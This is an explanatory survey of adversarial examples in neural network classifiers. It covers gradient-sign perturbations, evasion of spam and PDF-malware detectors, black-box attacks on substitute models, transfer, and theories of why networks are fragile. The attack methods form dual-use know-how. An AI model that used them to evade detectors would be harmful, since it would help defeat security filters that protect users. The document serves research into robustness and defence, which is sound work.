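# Neural network instability and adversarial examples as obstacles to deploying AI

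## What it means for a neural network to be unstable

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object shown, through a long series of simple calculations. Developers set the numbers that control these calculations by training the network on examples. A network is unstable if a slight change to its input can greatly change its output. For example, a network that labels a photograph correctly can give it an entirely different label after a change that no person would notice. Researchers call a change to an input a perturbation. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that the network gives a wrong answer.

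*A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, shows a photograph of a peacock that a network classifies as a scorpion after a change too small to see. It adds that experiments suggest all convolutional neural networks, a type widely used on images, have the same vulnerability for almost any image. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) also lists object detection, tracking, language processing and speech recognition among the affected tasks. This matters to anyone deciding whether a product is ready for use, because the standard way of testing a network does not reveal the problem.

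### From pixels to a class

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to between 0 and 1. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each one is a list of 784 numbers.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018), an introduction for radiologists, describes how a network does this in layers. The early layers slide small grids of numbers across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the grid by the pixel values beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image contains a particular pattern, such as a vertical edge. Later layers repeat the operation on the results of earlier ones, so they respond to more complex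 patterns. The last layers combine the results into one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The class with the highest value is the network's answer. People usually call that value the network's confidence, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that answers with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

Training sets the network's weights, the numbers inside its layers. Developers run the network on images with known labels and compute a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. They compute the gradient, the rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and use it to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this process many times. After training, they run the network on a test set, labelled images that they kept out of training.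 The network's clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered images that it labels correctly.

The same mathematics works on the image. If the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss, or the score for some class, changes with each pixel. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes a network that classifies a picture as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the picture slightly changes both figures, and an attacker who can compute the gradient knows which way to change each pixel to raise the figure for "cat".

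### Measuring a small change

To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a rule for measuring its size, which mathematicians call a norm. Two norms appear throughout the research. If a perturbation r changes the n values of an image by r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, then:

- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |rᵢ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image, √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²).

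The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same changes differently. If each of the 784 pixel values in an MNIST digit changes by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.06 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.06 × √784, or 1.68. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a change of size 1 under both norms. The single-pixel change is therefore much larger than the first change under ℓ∞ but smaller under ℓ2.

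The budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed, and it means little unless the norm is also stated. Outside image recognition, other measures may suit better, such as the number of words a spammer changes to get past a spam filter.

Every possible image corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The network divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where its answer switches from one class to another. An adversarial example lies on the wrong side of that boundary but within the allowed distance of an image on the right side. In an unstable network, the boundary passes very close to ordinary images in at least some directions.

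Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved each pixel value by 0.007 in the direction of that sign. This change, ε = 0.007 in the ℓ∞ norm, corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file, or about one brightness level out of 256. The altered photograph still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

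GoogLeNet classified the perturbation alone as "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence, so the perturbation was not a faint picture of a gibbon. Because the network's confidence was higher for the altered photograph than for the original, a product that sent uncertain answers to a human for review might well have stopped the original but would have let the altered one through.

The same method worked on many images besides the panda. With ε = 0.1, Goodfellow and colleagues made another network misclassify 87.15% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels. The values in these images had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this budget was considerably looser than the panda's. They attributed the effect to many tiny changes adding up in a network that behaves almost linearly.

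Such examples are now easy to make. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) includes an image of a golden retriever that a network trained on over a million images classifies as a cabbage butterfly. Making it took only one significant edit to a published software demonstration, which was to replace the target "great white shark" with "cabbage butterfly".

### How researchers found the weakness

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before anyone did so with a deep (many-layered) network. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. These filters were linear classifiers, which assign a weight to each feature of a message, such as a word, and add up the weights. A few careful changes to a message could defeat them and leave it readable. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words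 typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting their text inside attached images. When filter designers responded with software to extract this text, spammers covered the images with random noise.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) turned such tricks into a general method. "Test time" means that the attacker alters only the inputs to the finished classifier, not its training data. The attacker starts with a malicious file and changes it step by step, following the gradient of the classifier's score towards "legitimate" while staying within a fixed maximum distance of the original. The researchers first made a classifier mistake a handwritten "3" for a "7", then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files that worked by counting keywords. They only added keywords, since removing content can corrupt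 a PDF. Five to ten additions were enough to get past a linear detector almost every time.

The PDF experiments also varied what the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker lacks that knowledge. Biggio and Roli use "gray-box" for cases in between. Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the type of classifier and the features it used, but had neither its weights nor its training data. This attacker collected 100 files, trained a substitute classifier on the labels the target gave them, and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker usually knows something about the target. For example, anyone attacking a classifier of animal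 pictures knows that its inputs are pixels and that its developers trained it on pictures of animals.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other PDF detectors because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate files, the search could continue and evasion became much more frequent. The earlier difficulty in evading the networks was therefore not evidence that they were stable.

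In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the same kind of failure in deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong class of their choosing, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that made the network assign x + r to that class while keeping x + r a valid image. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and image they tried, they found an adversarial example very close to the original. After they altered one set of randomly chosen photographs this way, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one "ostrich".

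They then fed the altered images to networks that had not been used to make them. An adversarial example is said to transfer when it fools a network other than the one it was built on. For one of these tests, the researchers divided the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had different layer sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. The table gives the share of test digits that each network got wrong. Size here means the ℓ2 norm divided by √784, which is a kind of average change per pixel.

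| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial examples built on A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial examples built on A, enlarged to size 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

Perturbations just large enough to fool network A rarely fooled network C, causing 5.9% errors, against 2.4% for random noise. Enlarging the same perturbations raised network C's error rate to 43%, while random noise of the new size still caused only 2.7%. An attacker with access to neither the target network nor its training data could therefore still succeed often by making larger changes to the input. These were small networks on a simple task, so the percentages are weak evidence about modern commercial products, but the results showed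 that the errors were not specific to a single network.

### What a test score leaves open

Network A had a clean accuracy of 98%, but networks with that accuracy can behave very differently on average inputs in actual use, on randomly disturbed inputs, and on the worst input within a perturbation budget.

Clean accuracy comes closest to describing average inputs, but only under an assumption. Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that most machine learning work has assumed that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, which roughly means the same source. If the inputs in use also come from that source, the test score is a fair estimate of how often the network will be right. If a customer installs a different camera, the estimate may no longer hold, even though nobody is trying to fool the network.

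Random disturbances, such as sensor noise, raised Network A's error only from 2% to 2.2%. In a more extreme trial, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Random changes do little harm because some raise a score while others lower it, and they largely cancel. Bastounis and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, for linear and quadratic classifiers, robustness to random perturbations exceeds robustness to worst-case ones by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the number of input values. If image classifiers behave similarly, having a hundred times as many pixels makes this factor ten times as large, so tests with random noise are less informative about the worst case as images get larger.

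Robust accuracy measures how a network performs on the worst input within a budget. It is the share of test inputs that the network still answers correctly under a stated attack and budget. Network A's robust accuracy was zero under adversarial perturbations almost the same size as the random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues report that a simple linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had a clean accuracy of 98.4%, but a robust accuracy of 1% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read. Their attack provably finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget for a linear classifier, but attacks on deep networks usually have no such guarantee. A weak attack makes robust accuracy look higher than it is, as the stalled search did with the PDF detectors.

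A network can do well on a test set even when almost every image in it lies close to one that the network gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a possible explanation, that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set never or rarely contains one, yet so dense that one lies near virtually every test image. If this is even roughly right, a larger test set of ordinary images will not reveal the errors, because they lie where ordinary images do not occur.

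An error's rarity gives little protection once someone has a reason to look for it. A spammer can search for a message that gets past the filter, then send it many times. Because adversarial examples can transfer between networks, the spammer can search on a substitute network, where the developer cannot see the attempts. Rarity offers more protection when nobody can alter the inputs or nobody would gain from altering them. For such systems, ordinary changes of data source and random disturbances may deserve more of the testing effort.

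Worst-case performance can also change which network a developer should release. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on unaltered inputs, so a developer who tested only on those would choose it, but its accuracy falls faster as attacks become stronger. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers identify likely attacks, simulate them, add countermeasures where necessary and repeat the process before deployment. The alternative is to respond only after attackers find a weakness, as the makers of spam filters did for much of the 2000s.

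## Why small input changes alter a trained network's answer

Researchers disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Some have proved theorems that apply to every possible classifier. Others look for the cause in what training produces: the weights, the patterns in the data that the network responds to, and the way it represents those patterns internally. The cause affects which fixes a developer should try. For example, if the fault lies in the training images, a different network design trained on the same images will probably have the same problem.

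### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the panda's misclassification on many tiny changes adding up. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which computes a score from n input values:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The classifier picks one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. A perturbation r changes the score by w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, no rᵢ can exceed ε in either direction, so no term can contribute more than ε|wᵢ|. An attacker who wants to raise the score can reach this maximum in every term at once, by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The largest possible shift is therefore

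ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If the average |w| is 0.01, the weights' absolute values sum to about 1,505. The attacker can then shift the score by about 5.9 by changing each input value by at most ε = 1/255, or one brightness level. When softmax converts scores into probabilities, raising one class's score by 5.9 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 365.

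If every value instead moves up or down by one brightness level at random, the typical shift is ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²). When every weight has size 0.01, this is about 0.015, which changes the ratio of probabilities by only 1.5%.

The chosen perturbation is thus about 388 times as effective as the random one, and 388 is the square root of 150,528. The sum of n equal contributions is n times one contribution when they all have the same sign, but typically only about √n times one contribution when their signs are random, so the ratio between the two sums is about √n. The ratio is somewhat lower if the weights differ in size, and would be about 310 here for weights that follow a bell curve.

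Deep networks are nonlinear, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that smooth functions respond almost linearly to small changes, so the gradient at the image takes the place of a linear model's weights. They derive the smallest perturbation that closes the gap between two classes' scores. Its size in the ℓ∞ norm is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' gradients. If those differences average 0.01 over 150,528 values, a change of about 1.7 brightness levels per value closes a gap of 10.

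This explains why a single gradient calculation is often enough to fool a network, but high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. The sum grows with n only if the weights don't shrink as inputs are added. Real differences between classes also add up over many pixels, so a linear classifier whose weights match those differences can separate the classes by far more than an attacker can shift the score. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019) cites earlier work that trained linear classifiers to resist attacks as evidence against the idea that linearity causes the weakness.

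Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that some adversarial examples for deep networks lie where the linear approximation fails, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity means that finding a perturbation takes little computation, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily.

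### Layers can multiply a change

Each layer of a deep network can enlarge a change it receives from the previous layer. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant to each result, and applies an activation function to each number. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

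The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output changes as each input value changes. By the chain rule of calculus, the Jacobian of the whole network is a product with two matrices per layer:

J = D_L W_L × … × D₂ W₂ × D₁ W₁

Here W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices of the L layers, and each D holds the slopes of that layer's activation function at the current input. The norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the ℓ2 length of any vector. If no activation slope exceeds K, then, as Bastounis and colleagues show,

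‖J‖ ≤ K^L × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖.

ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so K = 1. Ten ReLU layers whose matrices each have norm 2 can enlarge a small change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The sigmoid, an older S-shaped function, never has a slope above 1/4, so with the same ten matrices the bound would be (2 × 1/4)¹⁰, or about 0.001.

The actual factor is usually far below the bound, because the bound assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as it can. That would require the change that one layer stretches most to come out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, but together they leave every change at its original size. Ten layers alternating this way would have a true factor of 1 and a bound of 1,024. ReLU lowers the true factor further, because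 it blocks any change to a negative value that stays negative.

A small product of norms therefore proves that a network is stable, but a network with a large product may be stable too. Developers already discourage large weights to stop networks from memorising their training examples. Some researchers have gone further and constrained every layer so that it cannot enlarge a change. Bastounis and colleagues warn that such a constraint must reduce accuracy in some cases. A network has to respond strongly to the differences between a cat and a dog, and the product of norms doesn't distinguish this useful sensitivity from sensitivity to meaningless changes.

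### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. It is robust if it still correlates with the correct label after an attacker makes the most damaging change to the input within the allowed size limit. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

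In an extreme case, every cat photograph might be one brightness level too bright in certain pixels and every dog photograph one level too dark. A classifier could then tell cats from dogs perfectly using those pixels, and an attacker could reverse its answer by changing them by two levels. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that lowers the loss, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over such a faint signal.

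To test whether real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved each class to the next one on the list. Under the fixed rule, every cat received the target "deer".
3. They altered the image until the network assigned it to the target class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, this is about 2.3 brightness levels per value.
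4. They gave the altered image the target class as its new label. To a person, the result is a picture of a cat with the wrong label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered test images with the correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine broad classes of animal.

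| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is more surprising because the visible content of those images is consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned only that content would call cats "deer" and get almost every test image wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of deer.

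In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns. They used a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated as training proceeds. For each training image, they changed another, randomly chosen image until it produced the same values in the network's last hidden layer as the original, then gave it the original's label. The rebuilt images should therefore contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. As a control, they also rebuilt the images with an ordinary network.

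| How they trained the network (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

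Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller perturbation limit from 4.49% to 48.20%. This is strong evidence that the training data affect robustness, although adversarial training on the original images did much better.

Useful non-robust features would also explain transfer. Two networks that learn from the same kind of images are likely to pick up the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that alters those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples built on the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

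### Objections to the relabelling experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several follow-ups to the experiment, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on only ten features, all of which he could prove to be robust. With random targets it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features account for a good part of the 63.3% in the original experiment. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, the result for Restricted ImageNet.) With the fixed rule it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing. The original 43.7% with the fixed rule therefore remains good evidence for useful non-robust features, but the 63.3% with random targets is weaker evidence than it looks.

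Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and ran it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. He kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace concluded that wrong labels from a trained network leak information about that network, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this.

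Ilyas and colleagues replied that the leaked information consists of useful features. If the first network links green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network will learn the same partly correct link. The fixed rule also weakens Wallace's objection. In his experiment, the labels were the network's own plausible mistakes, so they contained information about what it had learned. Under the fixed rule, the labels come from a list, so any such information must have reached the second network through the perturbations.

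*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the most important objection. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still gave the correct answer. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, his examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Examples from a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

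When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his own examples, the new network got only 2.5% of the test images right, compared with 23.7% with the standard attack. It gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time because it had learned the visible content. Some adversarial examples therefore contain no useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

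Nakkiran also showed that a network can become unstable even when the data contain no fragile patterns. He generated 10,000 images, each nearly all black or nearly all white, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. He then trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed the network's answer on almost every test image. A network can fit a wrong label only if its output changes sharply between that image and its neighbours, and this steepness remains after training. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

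Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They had meant only that fixing the bugs would leave many adversarial examples behind, not that fragile patterns cause all of them. The distinction matters in practice because black-box attacks often depend on examples that transfer between networks, and Nakkiran's barely transfer.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful the fragile patterns are. They used the rebuilding method to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three were self-supervised, meaning that the network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. In the worst of the four cases, the robust version preserved 79% of the accuracy obtained with natural images, while the non-robust version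 preserved only 31%. Li and colleagues concluded that the fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

They also found that networks trained on the robust images had limited robustness against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, under an ℓ∞ budget. The earlier tests used ℓ2 budgets, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But if cleaner data give stability in one norm and little in another, the network itself must contribute to the weakness.

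### Networks that compress their inputs

A group at the University of Iowa attributes this instability to the network. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), by Xie and other members of the group, starts from the fact that a classifier reduces a large input to a few numbers. An MNIST classifier, for example, turns 784 pixel values into ten scores. An attacker then needs to alter only the small part of the input that those scores depend on.

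In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) work this idea out for an artificial problem. They generate d random lists of d numbers each. Every input is the sum of all d lists, each multiplied by +1 or −1, so there are 2^d possible inputs. The sign given to the last list determines the input's class.

Turning an input of one class into the matching input of the other class requires reversing the last list. This is a large change, because a list of d random numbers has an ℓ2 length of about √d. The best possible classifier picks the class of the known example nearest to the input, and it can withstand any perturbation up to a size proportional to √d.

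A linear network that classifies every input correctly is much less robust. Its score must not depend on the signs of the other d − 1 lists, so it can use only the part of the last list that is at right angles to all of them. In d dimensions, this part lies along a single direction and typically has a length of about 1, however large d is. An attacker has to reverse only this part, so the network has roughly 1/√d of the best possible robustness.

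The same square root appeared in the linear argument, which compared the worst perturbation of one classifier with a random one. Gao and colleagues instead compare the worst cases of two classifiers. They argue that a gap between random and worst-case perturbations cannot explain why neural networks are fragile, because the best possible classifier has such a gap too.

In small experiments, trained networks came close to the theory's predictions. In linear networks with 12 inputs, the 18 training runs that met the theory's assumptions had on average 36% of the best possible robustness, compared with a predicted 33%. One run that did not meet them had 78%, compared with a predicted 7%. In a test on nonlinear networks with 17 inputs, the attack needed only about 15% of the length of the last list to change the answer.

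The 1/√d figure is much less certain for photographs. For 150,528 inputs, it would mean that a network has 1/388 of the best possible robustness. The proofs of this rate mostly concern linear networks and random data. For nonlinear networks, the rate depends on assuming that the network's gradients point in random directions, but training is supposed to point them in useful ones. Nobody knows the best possible classifier for photographs either, so researchers have to estimate how large a change it could withstand. For MNIST, Gao and colleagues erased part of the stroke of a "7" until a network classified it as a "1", and used half the distance between the original and altered images as their estimate.

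In February 2026 the University of Iowa (2026) announced that the International Conference on Learning Representations had accepted the paper. The proceedings of a different conference, AAAI-26, contain a two-page student abstract by Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. The "May Be" in its title fits the evidence better than the "is" in the longer paper's title.

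### Features that share directions inside the network

Another recent explanation concerns how a network stores what it has detected. Many researchers think that a layer represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its internal values. A layer with 20 values can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs as long as only a few features are active at once.

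The linear argument applies to features as well as pixels, because an attacker can change many features together. Suppose a layer represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, with their directions spread out evenly. Each feature then has a typical overlap of about 0.2 with each of the other 99. If an attacker changes each of those 99 by just 0.05, in whichever direction helps, the value the network computes for the remaining feature shifts by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1.

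*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about extending this to practical networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 internal values and then reconstruct them. They controlled how many features a network stored by changing how often each feature was active. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, although it dropped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement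 of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

The evidence for practical networks is indirect because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis examined versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to reconstruct a layer's values from a few active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust classifiers, which suggests that those classifiers had less superposition. In the last block of layers, ordinary images activated about 126 features on average, compared with about 351 for images from a strong attack that takes many gradient steps and about 128 for images from a one-step attack. Not every attack, then, activates many extra features.

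In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled superposition more directly by inserting a narrow layer just before the network's final scores. On an artificial task, they calculated the best attack from the directions of the features and compared it with the attack found by a standard gradient method. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When they widened the layer so that every class had its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

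In image classifiers the effect was weaker. When a layer of only two values represented the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was just 58.7%. With ten values, that accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

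### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Most of these mechanisms can operate in the same network. Researchers could estimate how much each contributes by giving the network more internal space while keeping the training images fixed. This should make the network much more stable if superposition is the main cause, but have little effect if the main cause is fragile patterns in the images, because the network can still learn them. Results from the image classifiers with a wide final layer seem to support the fragile-pattern explanation, but the earlier layers may still have contained overlapping features. A decisive test would have to control superposition in every layer.

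If adversarial examples come from fragile patterns in the data, they should transfer between any two networks that learn those patterns, whereas the superposition explanation also requires the networks to arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on the same artificial task from different random starting weights. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the data left the arrangement of features to chance, but 98% did when correlations in the data forced almost the same arrangement on every network. Repeating this test with photographs would require pairs of networks that are equally accurate but arrange their features differently.

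The two explanations also lead to different predictions about the gradient. If large weight norms cause the instability, two networks with equally large gradients should be about equally fragile. If feature compression causes it, the network whose gradient points more directly towards the nearest real example of another class should be more stable. Researchers can measure the gradient's size and direction in an existing network, although finding the nearest real example is difficult for photographs.

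## Whether the instability can be removed in principle

A classifier can be stable on every input only if it assigns them all to the same class, which makes it useless. Any other classifier has a decision boundary, and arbitrarily small perturbations can change the class it assigns to inputs close enough to that boundary. The practical question is whether a network can be both accurate and stable, up to a stated size of perturbation, on the inputs it will receive in use. Some theorems on this question apply to every classifier under certain assumptions about the data. Others concern networks of a particular size or the algorithms that train them.

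### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

The best-known argument comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Bastounis and colleagues give a simple version in their survey. Take all the points at distance 1 from the centre of an n-dimensional space, which together form a sphere. Points with x₁ > 0, the northern hemisphere, belong to class A, and points with x₁ < 0 belong to class B. The correct classifier checks the sign of x₁, so its decision boundary is the equator. The argument has four steps:

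1. Every point on the sphere satisfies x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ² = 1.
2. If one picks points evenly from the whole sphere, all coordinates behave alike, so each square has an average of 1/n.
3. A quantity that is never negative can't often be far above its average. By Markov's inequality, the probability that x₁² is at least a is no more than 1/(na).
4. Setting a = 1/√n shows that the distance from the dividing plane, |x₁|, is at least 1/n^(1/4) with a probability of no more than 1/√n.

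For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, n = 150,528, and at most 0.26% of the points lie more than about 0.051 from the dividing plane. On a three-dimensional globe of radius 1, about 95% of the surface lies farther than that from the plane. Two random points on the high-dimensional sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so almost every point is much closer to the other class than to a typical member of its own.

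In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use a sharper bound than Markov's inequality. The share of the sphere further than ε from a given hemisphere is at most √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2). With n = 150,528, at least 99.93% of points can cross the equator by moving 0.01, which is 1% of their distance from the centre. A 1% change to every value of a mid-grey photograph would be about one brightness level.

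Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and a more complicated boundary doesn't avoid it. By the isoperimetric inequality, no region that covers half the sphere has fewer points within a given distance of it than a hemisphere does. In any classifier with two or more classes, at least one class covers at most half the sphere. The region outside that class therefore covers at least half, and almost every point of the sphere lies a short distance from it.

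### From the sphere to images

Images don't lie on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for the unit cube, the set of all lists of n values between 0 and 1. They considered any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half the cube. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the share of that class's members that the classifier gets wrong, either immediately or after a perturbation, is at least

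1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) later corrected the formula to this form in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the whole cube. If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, U is 2, and a budget of ε = 1 gives a share of 98.6%. Spread over 150,528 values, that budget allows a change of about two-thirds of a brightness level per value. A related theorem covers attackers who may change only a few values, but by any amount. If they can change 1,000 of the 150,528 values, the share is at least 99.5%. The results for ℓ∞ budgets on the cube are much weaker.

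All of these figures depend on U. If a class occupies only a tiny part of the cube, U is enormous, the formula gives a negative number, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The number of dimensions also matters less than it seems to. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by b². They proved that the ℓ2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of b. The ℓ2 length of the images grows by the same factor, so the larger images are no more vulnerable in relative terms.

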